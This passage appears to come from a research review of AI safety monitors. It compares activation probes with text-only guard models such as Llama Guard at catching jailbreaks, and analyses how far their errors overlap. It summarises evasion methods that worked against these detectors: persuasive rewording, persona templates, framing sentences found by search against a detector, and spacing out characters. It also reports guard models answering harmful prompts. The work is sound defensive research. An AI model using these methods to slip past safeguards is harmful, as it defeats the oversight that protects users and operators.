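Here $z_{1:T}$ is the sequence of activations, compressed to 64 numbers per token, and $T$ is its length. This model was trained on the same plain prompts as the probe. It caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the probe missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo. It also raised fewer false alarms on XSTest.

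We would expect this if the framing had moved the signal to other tokens. But the study did not include harmless requests inside the same templates, which Luo and colleagues did include in their matched design. XSTest prompts are short, plain questions, so a detector that reacted to any page of role-play instructions would do equally well here. It would also block people who wanted help with a harmless story.

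Even a real signal at the request wouldn't rule out inherited error. Instructions after the request could change the model's judgment by the last token, as with the role-play wrappers. A last-token probe would inherit that mistake, but a probe on the request would avoid it. The study didn't ask the model about each framed request, so its results can't distinguish this from a signal that only moved to a different position.

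### Harmful and legitimate requests on one topic

Another weakness is that a probe can detect a dangerous subject without distinguishing harmful requests about it from legitimate ones. Schwarz's matched pairs expose this weakness, with AUROC far lower on them than on broad data. Language models wrote the pairs in similar forms, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each by hand.

He fitted the difference-of-means probes to 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, using the highest value of each activation dimension across the request's tokens. He then set the thresholds for 95% detection on another 100 AdvBench requests. The broad test in the table below uses the remaining AdvBench requests and harmless XSTest questions, and the matched test uses 70 pairs.

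| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched test | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Legitimate requests blocked, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

The probes blocked between 68.6% and 98.6% of the legitimate requests, but at most 1.2% of XSTest prompts. So alarming vocabulary alone rarely triggered them, though it did trigger the probes that Wang and colleagues trained. An operator who checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have found almost none. AUROC also fell for every model on three further sets totaling 380 pairs.

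The probes picked up some of the difference between harmful and legitimate requests. In 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model, the harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one. But the scores also varied by topic. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests about malware score 9 and 8, while those about tiger enclosures score 6 and 5. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the request about stealing a tiger also blocks the one about analyzing malware. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 22.9% to 32.9%.

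These probes erred mostly by raising false alarms, but other probes on the same activations erred mostly by missing harmful requests. Schwarz trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the same 200 prompts and set their thresholds by the same rule. The three probes blocked at most 21.4% of the legitimate requests, but caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful ones. In the broad test, they had caught at least 92.2% of the AdvBench requests.

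On Llama, the difference-of-means probe caught all 70 harmful requests and the support vector machine caught 14. Both probes used the same activations, so how Llama represented the requests can't explain the difference. The difference came from how Schwarz fitted the probes and where their thresholds fell.

Text-only classifiers did even worse on the matched pairs. Schwarz trained one classifier on word frequencies and another on short sequences of characters, using the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. The first classifier's AUROC fell from 0.976 on the broad test to 0.535 on the matched test, and the second's fell from 0.987 to 0.567. These classifiers don't read a language model's activations, so they could not have inherited an error from one. The training data is the most likely common cause. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic and wording as well as in harm, so a classifier can separate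 them without learning what makes one request about malware harmful and another legitimate.

This fits the surface-cue explanation. It also somewhat supports the idea that the requests are hard for detectors in general, although detectors with similar AUROCs may have failed on different pairs.

Sadhu and colleagues found a related problem in detectors that check text against written rules. In one example, a company kept personal data for 400 days under a rule that requires deletion within 90. A guard model flagged the violation, but it also flagged the same case when the rule was missing or replaced by an unrelated one. Removing or swapping the rule left accuracy unchanged for every probe and guard model they tested. Some of the guards never receive the rule, so they couldn't have used it. But another guard usually identified the right clause, yet barely changed its verdict when a permissive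 clause replaced it.

A classifier based on word frequencies matched the probe's average AUROC of 0.728 on collections left out of the training data. But the two differed a lot on the regulatory cases, where the probe scored 0.783 and the word classifier 0.523. Activations can therefore provide information that word frequencies don't, even when the probe doesn't use the rule it is supposed to apply.

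### Is the fault in the probe or the model?

Schwarz next trained new probes for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on the matched pairs. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.980 and 0.995 on pairs held out of training, and between 0.930 and 0.982 on two of the other sets, which had 120 and 217 pairs.

This result shows that the models' activations differed between harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic, but the original probes failed to use that information. The models' weights didn't change, and if their activations had been the same for both kinds of request, no choice of labels could have taught a probe to separate new pairs.

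The new labels may not explain all of the improvement, because these probes also read a different layer and token, and the prompts now included the chat template. Another of Schwarz's probes did well without any labels from the matched pairs. He fitted it to 3,008 requests in 43 categories of harmful and harmless content, and adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It gave the harmful request the higher score in all 70 pairs on each of the three models. With thresholds set on other requests from the same collection, it caught 66 to 68 of the harmful requests and blocked 11 to 18 of the legitimate ones. On the other three sets, it caught 80.6% to 90.7% and blocked 5.1% to 14.0%. Schwarz chose this design after seeing that it ranked the pairs well, so these figures may be optimistic.

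That the activations contain the distinction doesn't mean that the model uses it to judge harm. Text-only classifiers trained on the matched pairs also reached AUROCs of 0.908 to 0.955, and a separate analysis found no measurable gain from adding predictions based on activations to predictions based on text. The wording of the pairs therefore gives away much of the answer, and the retrained probes may be reading that wording from the activations. (An automated check with GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 94.2% of Schwarz's labels, but judged the two requests to have the same form only 72.1% of the time.)

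If a probe does well after retraining, the model must still represent the difference between the requests, but it could judge a request wrongly anyway. Schwarz's pairs contained no jailbreaks, so they can't show whether a retrained probe would catch the requests that such a model misjudges.

### The model's answer and the probe's score, pair by pair

Only one of these experiments, by Schwarz, compares a model's own judgment with the probe's score item by item. He showed 151 matched pairs of requests to Qwen2.5 32B and asked which request in each pair would be more harmful to fulfil. He asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the requests, and Qwen was right both times on 144 pairs. After he inserted a space between every two characters, Qwen was right both times on 146 pairs.

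The probe was less robust. Schwarz counted 135 pairs on which Qwen was right in all four trials and the probe had flagged the original harmful request. The probe missed the version with added spaces on 50 of them (37%). With underscores instead of spaces, it missed 45 of 135.

In these cases Qwen judged the pair correctly and the probe still missed the harmful request, so the misses don't look inherited. But the comparison favoured Qwen. The probe read only the first 64 tokens, and the added characters made every request longer than that, so the probe may never have reached the harmful part. When Schwarz added spaces only to common words such as articles and prepositions, which lengthened the requests much less, the probe missed just 1 of 138. Qwen also saw the legitimate request beside the harmful one, which probably makes the harm easier to recognise than in a single prompt.

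Added spaces also give Qwen no reason to judge a request less harmful. A claim to be the zoo's security auditor might give it one, but nobody in these experiments tested both a model's own judgment and its probe on the same claim.

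## Do guard models that read only the text catch what probes miss?

Guard models catch some of what probes miss, but not reliably. They catch most attacks that leave the harmful request in plain words, including one kind that a probe missed every time. They do much worse when the attacker rewords the request. The softly worded requests they miss are often ones that the protected model answers, so similar wording can fool both models even though the guard model doesn't read the protected model's activations.

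### Latent Guard against Llama Guard 3

Zhao and colleagues compared their probe, Latent Guard, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on prompts that had already jailbroken each protected model. Each cell shows the share of prompts that Latent Guard caught, followed by the share that Llama Guard caught.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewriting | 41.6% / 0.0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
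| Persona template | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Optimised suffix | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |

Llama Guard missed nearly all the persuasive rewrites, while Latent Guard caught a good share of them on every model. Templates on Qwen2 gave the opposite result, with Latent Guard missing almost half and Llama Guard fewer than one in ten. (Llama Guard's figures vary between models because different prompts jailbroke each one.)

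Both detectors ran at their default thresholds, not at a common false alarm rate. On harmless XSTest questions that the models had refused, Latent Guard raised false alarms on 0% to 21.5%, compared with 15.6% to 50% for the other detector, so it wasn't simply blocking more prompts of every kind. But Zhao and colleagues had used other XSTest questions to build Latent Guard.

Latent Guard did worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots. The Llama 2 version flagged about 65% of the safe messages, compared with 7% for Llama Guard. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught fewer unsafe messages than Llama Guard and flagged more safe ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to their small, narrow set of training examples.

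### A framed attack that only the guard stopped

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a guard model performed far better than a probe. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, a chat model with weak safety training. These included an 8-billion-parameter guard model and two linear probes, one on a middle layer and one on an early layer.

The attacks used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. For each request, an automated search put fluent framing sentences in front of the original words and kept the combinations that made the model most likely to start its reply by agreeing. The search ran separately against each safeguard to find prompts that the safeguard would let through. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the plain requests, both alone and with the same gibberish suffix added to each. They later repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, with new probes.

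| Share of prompts blocked | Vicuna: plain | Vicuna: suffix | Vicuna: framed | Llama 2: plain | Llama 2: suffix | Llama 2: framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Mid-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% | 94% | 93% | 49% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 0% |

Without a safeguard, the framed attacks got a harmful reply from Vicuna 74% of the time. The mid-layer probe reduced this rate only to 73%, while the guard model reduced it to 3%.

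The mid-layer probe could detect harm in plain requests, with an AUROC of 0.933 on JailbreakBench's harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. Framing lowered its average score on the harmful requests by 66.4 points. The probe missed all 300 framed attacks. The highest score among them was −10.5 and the threshold was −5.2, so the operator would have had to lower the threshold by at least 5.3 points to catch even one.

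The mid-layer probe had also learned something other than harm, since it could tell two collections of harmless prompts apart with an AUROC of 0.792. The early-layer probe was better at telling those collections apart (0.866) than at detecting harm (0.643), and Alotaibi and Ahmed describe it as largely a topic detector. The framing sentences could therefore have lowered the mid-layer probe's score by making a prompt resemble ordinary instructions, regardless of whether Vicuna represented the request itself as harmful.

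Harmless requests inside the same framing would help to test this, but the experiment had none. Their absence also makes the guard's 96% harder to interpret. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard recognised the framing as a jailbreak attempt. If so, it might also block a harmless request in the same framing.

### Plain words and rewritten requests

The guard results in these two experiments conflict less if we separate attacks that keep the request's original wording from attacks that reword it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Llama Guard caught at least 97.8% of the suffix attacks and 50% to 91.4% of the template attacks, which both keep the original wording, but at most 17.8% of the persuasive rewrites. In the Vicuna experiment, the guard caught 96% of the framed attacks, which also keep the original wording.

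Alotaibi and Ahmed's second attack tests this explanation more directly. A language model read Vicuna's reply and rewrote the whole prompt instead of adding sentences to it, with the same goal as before. This search tried a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 in the first attack.

| Share of attempts that got a harmful reply | Added framing sentences | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
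| No safeguard | 74% | 22% |
| Mid-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

With far fewer attempts, the second attack did worse against everything except the guard, where its success rate rose from 3% to 19%. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the rewritten requests looked harmless to the guard. They also point out that 81% of the rewritten attacks still failed against it. But 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so under this attack the guard made little difference. (Each search produced its own prompts, so small gaps between these rows don't mean much.)

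Rewriting a harmful request doesn't always get it past a guard model. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 detected between 61% and 100% of rewrites from PAIR, an automated attack, depending on the target model. For AutoDAN-T, another automated attack, the range was 18% to 49%. A rewrite can leave the harmful goal obvious or hide it under talk of education and prevention.

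Whether an attack adds text to the request or rewrites it explains the text-only guard's results better than the probe's. The templates and the framed attacks both left the request intact, yet Latent Guard caught every successful template on both Llama models, while the mid-layer probe on Vicuna caught none of the framed attacks.

### Attacks tuned to the detector

The probe on Vicuna was tested against a search designed to evade it, whereas Zhao and colleagues used attacks that were not designed to evade Latent Guard. The probe was also easier for the search to evade than the guard model was, because the search could check every candidate against the probe. The guard model took too much compute to run that often, so the search used it only in rounds.

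Tuning prompts against the probe explains little of its failure on Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 final prompts, 100 from each of eight searches, and ran every safeguard on all of them. Most of the searches had not used the mid-layer probe, but it still blocked only 30 of the 800 prompts, while the guard blocked 786. Of the 100 prompts from the search run without a safeguard, 76 worked on the unprotected model and 75 still worked with the probe in place.

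A search that only tries to make Vicuna agree therefore finds prompts that also get past the probe. We would expect this if the probe inherited Vicuna's misjudgments, but also if it measured Vicuna's tendency to refuse, which the search was directly reducing.

### Thresholds and the choice of guard

A guard can catch more attacks by blocking more prompts of every kind. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) compared Llama Guard with JBShield and GradSafe, two detectors that use a language model's internals. Llama Guard rejected more attacks, but it also rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while JBShield rejected one and GradSafe three. The paper attributes the low false alarm rates of JBShield and GradSafe to more permissive rules, so its attack results don't show which kind of detector is better at recognising harm.

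This explanation doesn't work for Vicuna. With either the guard or the mid-layer probe, 26 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests got no answer. Vicuna refused eight of them without any safeguard. On a second collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, more went unanswered with the guard (35%) than with the probe (25%), but this difference is much smaller than the gap between 96% and 0% on framed attacks.

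Guard models can perform very differently, and a newer version isn't necessarily better. *RealGuard* (2026) reports average F1 scores for classifying requests of 68.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 65.5 for Llama Guard 4. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) WildGuard, from another developer, scored 77.8, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 76.6 or 83.7, depending on how strictly it treated borderline cases. Llama Guard's failure on persuasion may therefore reflect its own weaknesses as much as the limits of text-only detection.

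### The same comparison at equal false alarm rates

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, rebuilt Latent Guard on 15 models and compared it with Llama Guard 3. The 1,712 harmful test prompts were requests made persuasive, rewritten as jailbreaks, or altered with changes such as slang or misspellings. The 536 harmless prompts included 300 with jailbreak-style wrapping. To equalize false alarm rates, they set every detector's threshold for each model so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, a median of 4.5%.

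| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, last token of the instruction | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard method, last token of the template | 0.779 | 43.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier, 2,000 examples per class | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |

Llama Guard beat the published version of Latent Guard on every model. On the persuasive prompts alone, its AUROC was 0.119 higher. Llama 3 8B appears in both papers, so the choice of protected model can't fully explain why the two methods rank in the opposite order in the other paper.

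The selection of prompts probably explains some of the difference. Zhao and colleagues tested only prompts that had succeeded in getting an answer, while Mishra and colleagues tested all of them. Llama Guard's scores also follow refusals more closely than Latent Guard's do. Mishra and colleagues compared prompts with the same harm label and a similar refusal rate across the other models. A rise of one standard deviation in Llama Guard's score went with about 1.9 times the odds that a model refused, compared with about 1.4 times for Latent Guard at the end of the instruction. Llama Guard therefore tends to score a prompt lower when the model answers it, so testing only answered prompts could hurt its results more.

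Latent Guard outperformed Llama Guard when it was moved to the end of the template, but that position mostly reflects the model's decision to refuse. There, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused but only 18% of those it answered. Llama Guard did about as poorly on the answered prompts, flagging 19%.

Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as "answered" if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so the term overstates the danger. When they audited 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

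### When the protected model resists the attack

With no safeguard, the framed attack succeeded on about 15 of 100 requests on Llama 2, compared with 74 on Vicuna. The guard's block rate was 96% on both models, but the mid-layer probe's was 0% on Vicuna and 49% on Llama 2.

This is consistent with probes inheriting their model's misjudgments. If a probe misses attacks because its model misjudges them, a probe on a model that misjudges fewer attacks should miss fewer, while a guard that reads only the text should miss the same attacks whichever model is used.

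In a closer analysis that counts 48 blocked prompts instead of 49, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the unprotected Llama 2 had given a harmful reply for only one of those 48 requests. Across all the searches, the probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts on Llama 2, but most of those would have failed anyway.

Still, this is only one comparison, and Vicuna and Llama 2 differ in many ways besides how often they misjudge requests. The probe on Llama 2 caught 93% of suffix attacks, while the one on Vicuna caught 22%. Suffixes rarely changed the harm reading in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so the Llama 2 probe may just be the better detector.

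The 49% also depends on how long the search ran. The search had nearly reached its goal of making the model agree on Vicuna, but was still far from that goal on Llama 2. The 48 blocked prompts come from requests for which the search ran out of attempts before finding a prompt that evaded the probe. It found one for each of the other 52 requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore don't count the 48 as successes for the probe. A longer search might have reduced the number of blocked prompts without any change in what Llama 2 recognises as harmful.

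Neither model was asked to judge whether the requests were harmful, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that misjudges a harmful request from one that judges it correctly and complies anyway. A probe that detects refusal would also do better on a model that refuses more.

### Fifteen models instead of two

Mishra and colleagues tested whether a probe's score follows the behaviour of the particular model it reads. They took pairs of models, A and B, and kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC of the probe on A for predicting A's refusals on those prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. Their measure is

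$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Suppose both probes scored each prompt only on how harmful its text looks, and so gave it the same score. If those scores ranked A's refusals above B's in 70% of comparisons, they would rank B's above A's in the other 30%, and the measure would be 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. A positive value means that each probe's scores track its own model's refusals.

On 1,048 prompts, the median for Latent Guard was 0.04 at the last token of the instruction and 0.23 at the last token of the template. For comparison, using each model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal gave 0.45. A probe thus inherits very little of its model's decision at the end of the instruction but a good deal at the end of the template.

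Persuasion lowered the AUROC of the instruction-token Latent Guard on all 15 models, by 0.10 to 0.37. Most of this drop probably doesn't come from one model's peculiar decisions, since Latent Guard hardly follows them. The drop disappeared with a linear probe that read the same position and was trained on 2,000 examples per class. The activations therefore still contained evidence of harm, but Latent Guard failed to use it.

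The test has two limits. It measures refusals, so it could miss misjudgments that refusals don't reveal. The measure would also stay near zero if persuasion misled all the models in the same way, because they would rarely disagree about those prompts. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't rule out a component that every model shares.

### Guard models misjudge requests too

Softer wording gets requests past many guard models. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four guards on 647 requests at each of three levels of bluntness. The protected model answered 340 requests at the softest level and 12 at the bluntest. All four guards flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. Llama Guard 3 caught 4% of the softly worded requests that the model answered, which is close to its results on Zhao and colleagues' persuasive rewrites. The best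 guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 55%.

The most informative cases are 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. The best guard let through about four in nine of the softer versions, and the worst let through more than nine in ten. Allowing false alarms on 10% of harmless prompts instead of 0.1% helped, but the guards still missed more than a third on average. Some softer versions may ask for less, in which case letting them through isn't a mistake. If they ask for the same thing, the guards make many of the same mistakes as the model they protect, even though they don't read its activations.

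A guard model can also answer a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. The paper suggests that the framing of the prompts caused the guards to depart from their role as classifiers, and that the weakness comes from building guards out of general-purpose assistants. In these cases, unlike in an ordinary miss, the safeguard itself produced harmful content.

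These tests don't examine stories, hypotheticals or claims of authority separately. Authority is especially awkward because the right verdict depends on combining what the user asks for with what the user has permission to do. Sadhu and colleagues, who found that guards and probes ignored written rules, also built a stricter test of a similar skill.

The researchers wrote 200 sets, each with two rules and two scenarios that combine into four cases. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90 days, while the company keeps data for 30 days in one scenario and 400 days in the other. Each scenario breaks one rule and satisfies the other, so a detector that looks at only the rule or only the scenario can do no better than chance.

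| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.50 | 6.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Difference-of-means probes | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on these cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Language model, one-word verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same language model, reasoning first | 0.849 | 74.4% |

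Latent Policy Guard is the only guard in the table that receives the rule. It usually identified the right clause but barely used it, since replacing that clause with a permissive one changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

The last two rows come from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the problem is reaching a verdict in one step. The comparison is uneven, though, because Sadhu and colleagues ran the reasoning version on only 40 of the 200 sets, and it used much more computation.

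These cases concern regulation and contain no jailbreaks. But if guards treat a claim of authority the way they treat a rule, they will mostly react to how harmful the request sounds. Such a guard might correctly block a thief who claims to be auditing the zoo's security, but it would also block the real auditor. It might let either through if they worded the request mildly enough.

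## How far do the errors of probes and guard models coincide?

Nobody appears to have measured this overlap well enough to give a figure. The closest published number is a correlation of 0.063 between the failures of a guard model and those of a probe. This doesn't show that their errors are independent, because the guard failed on only about three requests in each run, which would keep the correlation close to zero whatever the two detectors had in common. Separately built language models share many errors, but the evidence comes mostly from answering questions and comparing replies, not from detecting attacks.

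### What a second detector adds

Suppose an operator runs both a probe and a guard model, and blocks a prompt if either one flags it. The only attacks that get through are the ones both detectors miss. If they miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, counting each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations. The formula is exact, since it only rearranges the definition of correlation.

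If a probe misses 30% of attacks, a guard model misses 20%, and their errors are independent, 6% of attacks get past both. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises this to about 15%, because the guard now misses half of the attacks that get past the probe instead of a fifth. A guard that missed 40% of attacks, but independently of the probe, would let only 12% past both. Choosing a good pair therefore requires knowing how the detectors' errors correlate as well as how accurate each one is.

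A second detector helps if it catches anything the first one misses, even when their errors are correlated. In this example the correlation can't go above 0.76. At that maximum, the probe misses every attack the guard misses, and 20% of attacks get through both. Adding the guard still cuts missed attacks by a third compared with using the probe alone.

Overlap is an advantage when the errors are false alarms. Two detectors that each block 5% of harmless prompts will together block almost 10% if their errors are independent, but only 5% if they block the same prompts. A fair comparison between a pair and a single detector therefore has to set the pair's combined false alarm rate equal to the single detector's.

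### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose experiment put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, point out that two safeguards can "fail together" in three different senses:

- The same request can get past both, using a different prompt for each. An attacker might get the tiger question past the probe with one story and past the guard with another.
- The same prompt gets past both. This is the case that the formula describes.
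- An attacker who searches against the whole assembled system finds a prompt that beats it.

None of these determines the others. Even if attackers can beat each detector separately, each might still catch the prompts written to beat the other. An attacker who faces both at once may fail on requests that easily got past either one alone, or may find prompts that attackers missed when they targeted each detector separately.

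In all three senses, Alotaibi and Ahmed count a failure only when the prompt gets past the safeguard and the protected model then gives a harmful reply. Their figures therefore depend on the model's own behaviour as well as the detector's errors, which makes them harder to use as evidence about inherited errors.

### The same requests, attacked separately

The search for fluent framings ran three times on the same 100 requests for each safeguard, and three times with no safeguard. The undefended runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, or 0.620 on average. No detector was present, so this overlap measures how much agreement the attack produces by itself, rather than any weakness that detectors share.

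The fifteen pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. The two probes had the highest, only 0.026 above the average correlation between two runs of the same attack without a safeguard. The three correlations without a safeguard differ by up to 0.094, and the typical confidence interval for a pair is 0.34 wide, so no pair of safeguards is clearly more correlated than two undefended runs.

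Much of the overlap is related to how easily each request gets a harmful answer out of Vicuna. When Alotaibi and Ahmed held constant the share of undefended runs that succeeded on each request, the average correlation for these fifteen pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In a statistical model that gives each request its own level of difficulty, difficulty accounts for 83% of the overlap. The reduction was only 48% when a language model rewrote the prompts, and 34% on Llama 2 7B, where the attack rarely succeeded and the undefended correlations ranged from 0.171 to 0.504.

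"Difficulty" here means how readily Vicuna itself answers a request. If Vicuna misjudges a request as harmless and the probe inherits the mistake, the undefended attack will succeed and the request will count as easy. Adjusting for difficulty therefore removes exactly the overlap that an inherited error would cause, so the 71% is not evidence against inheritance. Nor is it evidence for inheritance, since most of these safeguards blocked almost nothing and their failures were mainly Vicuna's. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude only that the safeguards aren't independent, and that their experiment can't trace the overlap to any particular pairing.

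### Why the 0.063 is uninformative

The correlation between the guard and the mid-layer probe averaged 0.063 over the three runs (0.102, −0.021 and 0.107).

The published figures fit a guard that failed on exactly three of the 100 requests in each run, while the attack on the probe succeeded on about 73. Even if all three of the guard's failures were also failures of the probe, the correlation would be only

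$$\frac{0.03 - 0.03 \times 0.73}{\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97 \times 0.73 \times 0.27}} \approx 0.11$$

Two of the three runs gave about the highest correlation possible. These correlations imply that the probe failed on all three of the guard's failures in those runs and on two of the three in the other run, so a single request moved the correlation from its maximum to below zero. Across the three runs, the probe failed on eight of the guard's nine failures, compared with 73% of all requests, but nine cases are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

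The same problem arises with a detector that almost never blocks. It misses nearly everything, including whatever the other detector misses, so there is almost no variation to correlate. If it never blocks, the correlation is undefined.

Near these extremes, the joint miss rate hardly depends on the correlation. If the guard misses 3% of requests, at most 3% can get past both the guard and the probe, even if the probe misses every request that the guard does. The operator then knows roughly how well the system resists this attack, but has learned almost nothing about whether the probe and the guard tend to miss the same requests.

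### The same prompts

On the 800 prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed ran through every safeguard, the correlations between the safeguards' failures ranged from 0.016 to 1.000. The perfect correlation was between the early-layer probe and a filter meant to block improbable text. Neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on whatever Vicuna wrote.

They identified such cases by correlating each safeguard's failures with those of the undefended model. The correlation was 0.942 for the mid-layer probe, so it changed very little, and 0.071 for the guard. Comparing the guard with this probe is therefore almost the same as comparing the guard with no safeguard. Vicuna gave about 590 harmful replies without a safeguard and about 11 with the guard, so adding the probe to the guard could have stopped at most those 11.

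A probe that blocks more prompts isn't necessarily more useful in a pair. On Llama 2, the mid-layer probe blocked far more prompts, but its correlation with the undefended model was still 0.965 because most of those prompts would have failed without it.

The rewritten prompts got past the guard and the mid-layer probe about equally often, so they look like a better test. But the range of correlations Alotaibi and Ahmed report for this attack, 0.033 to 0.326, covers only the pairs without the guard. The attack also succeeded about as often with no safeguard, so the probe's failures again mostly reflected when Vicuna complied.

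### The assembled system

Attacking all the safeguards together gave worse protection than the separate results predicted. Without the guard, attacks on the other six together succeeded 57.3% of the time, though only 47.3% of the requests had beaten all six in separate searches. The best of the six alone let through 64.7%. Attacks on both probes together succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 67% predicted and 73% for the mid-layer probe alone, so the second probe added no measurable protection.

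Alotaibi and Ahmed put such gaps down to safeguards interacting with each other. That may well be true of the full set, since one safeguard adds a prompt that encourages refusal and another has the model answer several scrambled copies of the request. It is a less convincing explanation for two probes that barely block anything. Each search fails on some requests by bad luck, so fewer requests will beat two separate searches than one. Take two undefended runs that each succeed on 74% of requests and have a correlation of 0.620. By the formula, both will succeed on

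$$0.74^2 + 0.620 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

which is the figure predicted for the two probes. Chance in the search is enough to produce that gap.

None of the four pairs attacked as a unit included the guard. The full set of seven safeguards did, and 2.3% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 3.0% against the guard alone, a difference of two attacks in 300. The extra safeguards had a much clearer effect on harmless requests. The full set left 83% of those on matching topics unanswered, compared with 26% for the guard alone.

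Cunningham and colleagues report that a probe combined with a separately trained classifier was more robust than either alone on a fixed collection of jailbreaks. They conclude that the probe picks up signals that complement the classifier's. The two detectors must therefore make some different errors. However, their probe also reads the model's reply, so part of the benefit may come from harm that isn't visible in the prompt.

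### Do separately built models make the same mistakes?

A guard model could make the same errors as the model it protects, even without using that model's activations, because developers train language models on similar text in similar ways. Much of the research on errors shared between models uses multiple-choice questions, where errors are easy to define.

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement says little about shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

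$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x)$$

Here $p_1(o \mid x)$ is the probability one model gives to option $o$ on question $x$, and $N$ is the number of questions. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two independent models that are right as often as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

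Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly and assign all probability to one answer. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they instead agree on 91%, their score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions. When two models have equal error rates and choose between two options, this score equals $\rho$ in the formula for joint misses.

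Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two collections of hard questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend isn't mainly due to the better models failing on whatever is hardest. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind developers deploy as chatbots.

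Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% at random. More accurate pairs chose the same wrong answer more often, even after controlling for developer and size.

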